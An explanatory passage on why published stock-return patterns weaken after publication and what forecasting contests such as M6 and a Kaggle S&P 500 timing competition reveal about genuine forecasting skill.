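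Because of the winner's curse, even a real pattern should weaken on new data. Suppose the true returns of all candidate patterns are spread around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and a study measures each one with standard error $s$. The best estimate of a pattern's true return is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

times the measured return. If $\tau$ is 1.7 times $s$, this fraction is 74%, so returns should fall by 26% on new data, just as McLean and Pontiff found before publication. In that case nearly every pattern would have a true return different from zero, and many of those returns would be large enough to matter.

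The studies also measure different things. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen tested whether the patterns exist, while McLean and Pontiff measured how much of the original return survived. The average pattern, which keeps 42% of its return after publication, can pass the first test and still disappoint an investor who expected all of it. Replication is also easier to test for shares than for an index. A pattern in shares can be tested on thousands of companies in each new country, but each country adds only one index, and national indices tend to move together.

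### Forecasting contests on later data

A contest can remove several of these problems, because entrants submit forecasts before the outcomes exist and the organisers count every entry. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that ran for 12 four-week rounds from March 2022 and covered 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds. In each round, teams chose a portfolio and gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in each fifth of the ranking, from worst to best.

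The forecast score compares cumulative probabilities with the outcome:

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\Big(\sum_{k\le j} q_k - \sum_{k\le j} f_k\Big)^2 .$$

Here $f_k$ is the forecast probability for fifth $k$, and $q_k$ is 1 for the fifth the asset landed in and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores zero, and a forecast of 20% for every fifth scores 0.16 on average. The baseline portfolio held all 100 assets in equal amounts, and the organisers scored portfolios by return divided by volatility.

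Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecast baseline, 47 (28.8%) beat the portfolio baseline, and 11 (6.7%) beat both. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect 23.3% of 28.8%, or 6.7%, to beat both. Teams that beat the forecast baseline were therefore no more likely than other teams to beat the portfolio baseline.

The scoring rule may be one reason. Suppose a volatile share is equally likely to finish in the bottom fifth or the top fifth. A forecast of 50% for each scores 0.20 whichever happens, which is better than the 0.24 for equal probabilities. A team could therefore beat the baseline by knowing which assets move most but not in which direction, which isn't enough to tell an investor what to buy.

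Three teams beat the forecast baseline in all 12 rounds. If each round were a coin toss, at least one of 163 teams would do this in only about 4% of contests, so some forecasting skill was probably real. One team had the best record against the portfolio baseline, beating it in 11 of 12 rounds. Coin tosses would give at least one team a record that good about 40% of the time.

M6 tested forecasts of how shares and funds would rank against each other, and its results come from a single year. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new entries in every round, and 39 submitted only once, so the contest understates what committed forecasters could do. All five winners of the forecasting prizes updated their entries every round.

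A later contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, was about the S&P 500 itself. According to TheJoAI's *Hull Tactical*, a listing of the contest, entrants had to predict the index's daily excess returns and choose how much to invest each day, from nothing to twice their capital, with volatility of at most 120% of the market's. Submissions closed on 15 December 2025, and CLIST, a directory of programming contests, dates the event to 16 June 2026. According to a competitor's project page on Ecosyste.ms, the score was a Sharpe ratio with penalties for failing to beat the market and for much higher volatility, so the baseline was holding the index.

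The contest's design is stricter than a backtest such as the one published by Hull Tactical, the investment firm behind the contest. In that backtest, an index-timing rule earned more than twice the annual return of buy-and-hold. But the contest's test lasts only six months, and an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. The best of 1,000 independent entrants with no skill would therefore have a Sharpe ratio of about 4.6.
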